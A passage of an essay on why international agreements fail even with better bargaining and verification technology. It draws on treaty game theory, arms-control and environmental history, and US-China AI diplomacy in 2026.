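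Having no agreement is dangerous too. If the arms agreement also lowered the chance of such a war from other causes by one in 1,000 a year, the country could accept an annual risk of up to about one in 830 from the fault. A government that thinks war is likely without a deal should therefore be willing to trust a less reliable system. Its rival may think war is much less likely, and would then reject the same system on the same test results.

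## What could still prevent agreement if the technology worked?

Even if states could bargain at no cost, see everything their partners did and trust the same mediator, some agreements that would benefit them all would still fail. Nobody can force a government to join a treaty, and a government that joins may later become strong enough to ignore it.

### Why a fourth state stays out

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modelled what happens when each state decides for itself whether to join an environmental treaty. In a simple version of the model, ten identical states can each cut their pollution. A cut costs the state making it 1 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 0.4. No state would make the cut alone, because it would pay 1 to gain 0.4. If all ten did, each would have a net gain of 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.

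The states that join do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members would not make the cuts, since each would get a benefit of 0.8 at a cost of 1. With three or more members, the cuts are worthwhile, but outsiders always gain more than members.

| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3 | – |

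Only the treaty with three members is stable. A fourth state stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 1.2 to 0.6. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then stop cutting and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.2. A treaty with all ten is unstable because any member can get 3.6 instead of 3 by leaving while the other nine keep cutting. The three-member treaty gives the ten states a total gain of 9, out of a possible 30.

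Barrett's most discouraging finding is that such treaties achieve the least when full cooperation would bring the largest gains. If each cut gave every state only 0.15, cutting would be worthwhile for members only if at least seven states joined, and a treaty of seven would be stable. That treaty would capture 70 percent of the possible gain, but even full cooperation would be worth only 0.5 to each state.

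Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson pointed out in 2000 that the Coase theorem assumes everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. If people can choose to stay away, free bargaining among those who take part is not enough. Even the treaty of three may not form, because the states have to work out which three will join. Joining raises a state's payoff by 0.2 only if exactly two others join, and lowers it by 0.6 if three or more do. If all ten states decide independently and with the same probability, each joins with a probability of about 11 percent in equilibrium, and three or more join only about 8 percent of the time.

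Better monitoring wouldn't help here, because the outsiders aren't cheating. They never promised anything.

### "Only if all join"

The ten states could add a clause under which the treaty takes effect only if all of them join. A state that refuses then gets 0 instead of 3, so every state joins.

This works only if the others can't change their minds. Once one state has refused, the remaining nine can gain 2.6 each by signing a new treaty without it. If the tenth state expects this, it will refuse and collect 3.6. The nine therefore have to make it impossible, or very expensive, to go ahead without it. Programs that act only if all the others run the same code could carry out the original clause, but the nine governments could replace their programs the next day. Each could instead put up a deposit of more than 2.6 that it would lose by cutting pollution without the tenth, and the money would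 have to go to someone who would never give it back. Parliaments seem unlikely to approve such a deposit, since it would fine their own country for polluting less.

Under a clause of this kind, the nuclear test-ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The other states built the monitoring network anyway and did not respond by testing weapons. Since 1998, only North Korea has openly set off a nuclear explosion. The nine therefore get many of the treaty's benefits without ratifying it, much as the tenth state does in the model.

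Such clauses also make each necessary state's consent valuable. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by countries that had produced at least 55 percent of developed countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization.

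Penalties for staying out have worked better. In Barrett's example, once three states are in, each further state loses 0.6 by joining, so a trade penalty of slightly more than 0.6 would bring in all ten. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has joined. But members have to be willing to impose the penalty, which also reduces their own trade.

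Full participation matters even more for a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, because a single country that carries on could make everyone else's restraint pointless, whereas one outsider in Barrett's model only reduces the benefit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They expect the two powers could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to permitted AI, and could use sanctions against the rest. They may be right, but the two powers would have to agree first.

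### Too many acceptable deals

Two states that both want a deal can still fail to reach one, because there are usually many deals that both prefer to no deal and no neutral way to choose among them. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this could happen to superintelligent negotiators too.

Suppose one deal gives A 7 and B 2, and another gives each of them 4. A's delegate insists on the first because its total is larger, while B's delegate insists on the second because the shares are equal. Both get nothing, although either deal would have been better for both of them. Some of the mackerel states want shares based on past catches, and others want shares based on where the fish now live.

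Insisting on fair terms can be reasonable, because a delegate that accepted anything better than nothing would be easy to exploit. Its developer or its training may therefore have given it a firm rule against unfair offers. People also differ in what they treat as fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. Torges cites a 2005 study in which average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent, whereas those of Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 percent.

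Delegates cannot resolve their dispute by agreeing on what counts as fair, because each standard favours one of them and they would have the same argument over which standard to use. A shared mediator would apply one standard to everyone, but the states would have to agree on that standard when they chose the mediator.

Torges thinks the developers of these systems may find it easier to agree than the systems themselves, because early on nobody knows which standard will favour whom. Governments could similarly fix the rule for sharing a fish stock before the stock starts to move, though it is too late to do this for mackerel.

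### Power that nobody can promise away

In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why there is no political version of the Coase theorem. If bargaining solved every problem, it would not matter who ruled a country, because a bad ruler's subjects could pay the ruler to govern well and everyone would be better off.

A hypothetical ruler takes 60 of a country's yearly output of 100. If the citizens were in charge, output would rise to 150. They could offer the ruler 70 a year to step down and still keep 80 for themselves, twice what they have now. But after the ruler steps down, the citizens have no reason to keep paying, so the ruler stays. The ruler could instead promise to take no more than 70 if the citizens build the factories that would raise output to 150. But once the factories are built, nothing stops the ruler from taking 110, so the citizens don't build them.

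Both deals fail even though everyone knows all the facts and can negotiate without difficulty. Ordinary contracts work because the state enforces them. Here one party is the state, or will be, and whoever holds power can't make a binding promise not to use it later. A country that expects to be far ahead in AI has the same problem. It can offer to share the benefits, and its rivals can believe the offer is sincere, but they still have to ask what would hold the country to it in ten years.

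Whether states can reach agreement depends heavily on how fast power shifts. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, A's chance of winning a war rose by 30 percentage points in a year, which met Powell's condition for war. If the same change took ten years and the two states could revise their settlement every year, each yearly shift would be only 3 points. The result, 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024, is far below the 0.2 that a war would destroy. This would leave room for a settlement, though it would not guarantee peace.

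AI could make power shift faster between states, for example by giving one country a sudden military advantage. It could also speed up bargaining, which would have the opposite effect, because the problem in Powell's model is how far power moves before the states can change their terms. AI delegates that could revise a settlement every month would help during rapid change, provided that the parliaments and generals on both sides could keep up with the revisions.

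Nobody knows how far AI will shift power between states. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether AI at or above human level would upset the balance between nuclear powers. Fearon, who wrote one of the chapters, doubts it would, because a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack that it could never rehearse under real conditions. The rival could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, which limits how far power can shift.

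Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may still attack first. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when neither side knows how far the other has got. Tools for checking data centres would then be valuable even without a treaty, although what they revealed could also be frightening.

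### Was verification ever the obstacle?

Past treaties only partly support the idea that monitoring is the bottleneck in international coordination. Forethought makes this claim, and many proposals for AI treaties start from it.

The best evidence that verification matters comes from nuclear testing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August, together with Britain, they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Whaling also provides evidence. Soviet fleets failed to report about 180,000 of the whales they killed after 1948, and this kind of fraud became much harder once foreign observers came on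 board in 1972.

States have signed agreements they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly continued a very large weapons programme after joining. Verification would have made the treaty more effective, but states signed without it.

Other agreements failed even though everyone could see what was happening. Battleships are hard to hide, but the naval limits that the great powers agreed to in Washington in 1922 lapsed because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American and British ones. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty ended five years later. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when its own published figures showed that it would miss its target by a wide margin. Russia announces its mackerel quota openly. Most of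 the UN's methane alerts also get no response.

The Montreal Protocol is an intermediate case. It began with figures that governments reported about themselves, and it worked. Monitoring did not create the agreement but later helped to rescue it. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

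A lack of verification seems to be a serious obstacle to limits on weapons that a state could build in secret, but a minor one for most environmental treaties, where governments usually know who is doing what and disagree about who should pay. This comparison may understate the importance of verification, since it leaves out treaties that were never proposed because nobody could have checked compliance.

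Inspections themselves can also prevent agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to reassure one side often shows it how to attack the other. An inspector that could answer only "yes" or "no" would greatly reduce this problem.

AI may be an especially bad case. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require its members to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware. Companies would join to avoid losing government customers. Making military systems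 distinguishable would make verification easier without limiting AI as a whole, so it would do little for anyone who thinks civilian AI is the danger.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then visited Washington. On the second day of the visit, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi, by contrast, called for safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

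The US and China nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for dealing with incidents that involve AI. Both governments announced this on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Beijing calls it an AI dialogue.

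The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the United States and China would share AI testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what should happen after a warning. The scholar Christopher LaRoche warned that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The governments had not announced a date for the November talks either, and it is unclear whether the talks took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

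Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the scope of that agreement is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he referred first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". The narrower wording would let a machine take minor actions without human involvement.

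*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an observer who sees a missile launch can't see whether a person approved it. The week Trump and Xi met, Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

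Wider efforts have been no more binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. A week later, when asked about another AI declaration, by the United States and nine other countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as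 Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Chatham House, a research institute in London, concluded before the September summit that neither Washington nor Beijing could accept enforceable terms for now. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and sees no reason to restrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept rules that would give outsiders access to secret models and training methods. Chatham House also expects the UN's habit of deciding by consensus to produce weak texts, and thinks a lasting system may come only after a crisis.

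The two governments have since made only agreements they can't enforce, which fits this view. Confidential verification could answer much of China's objection, since an inspector in a secure enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof, might show that a model follows the rules without revealing the model. But it would not address the American objection to having limits at all. Scher and colleagues similarly believe that their own proposal would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist.

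### When coordination works too well

Some agreements don't deserve to succeed. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union quickly and secretly agreed to divide Poland and the Baltic states between them. A discreet mediator would have made that agreement easier to reach. Technology that would let fishing nations check one another's catches would also let oil exporters check one another's output. Members of the oil cartel OPEC often produce more than they have promised, which benefits their customers.

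Defenders of these tools can reply that large states already have enough diplomats to collude, so easier bargaining should help small states most, including those that want to band together against a larger one. They can also argue that talks can stay secret even if the resulting deal is made public. The UN Charter already requires members to register their treaties, and a mediator could refuse to complete any deal until its terms were public. This would prevent secret deals between governments that want to use a respectable mediator, but not between governments willing to build their own.

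Monitoring an AI agreement could give a government records and powers to use against its opponents. Finding small data centres could require a whole country's electricity records and tens of thousands of visits to buildings, and enforcing a ban on dangerous research would mean questioning scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule and could leak sensitive information, but they think an unrestrained AI race carries more of this risk. For other treaties, an automated inspector that deletes what it reads may intrude less than a human inspector, who would remember it, though this depends largely on who can later change the questions the automated inspector is set to answer.

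Agreements can also last too long. Since 1983 the EU has divided most of its fish quotas by fixed national shares based largely on catches in the 1970s, and the shares have barely changed even though the fish have moved. If software carried out such a settlement, and changing it required everyone's consent, any state that gained from the old shares could block revision indefinitely. Easy renegotiation would partly solve this, because states would not need to sign 40-year agreements. But short agreements are weaker promises, and a country that invests heavily in reliance on an agreement will want it to last.

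The least obvious loss is information about which proposals are serious. A government that spends two years and its best diplomats on a proposal shows that it cares about the result. If a proposal costs $5, all 192 other members of the United Nations can send one, and the government that receives them can't tell which are serious. Slow talks also give journalists, legislators and neighbouring countries time to notice what is about to happen.

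States could deliberately replace some of what slow negotiations provide. A government could show that it was serious, without wasting anyone's time, by attaching a deposit to its proposal and losing it if it walked away from the terms it had offered. The size of the deposit would have to depend on the country's wealth, because an amount that hurts a poor country may not matter to a rich one. A fixed waiting period before any deal takes effect would give outsiders time to object, even if the delegates had finished in an afternoon.
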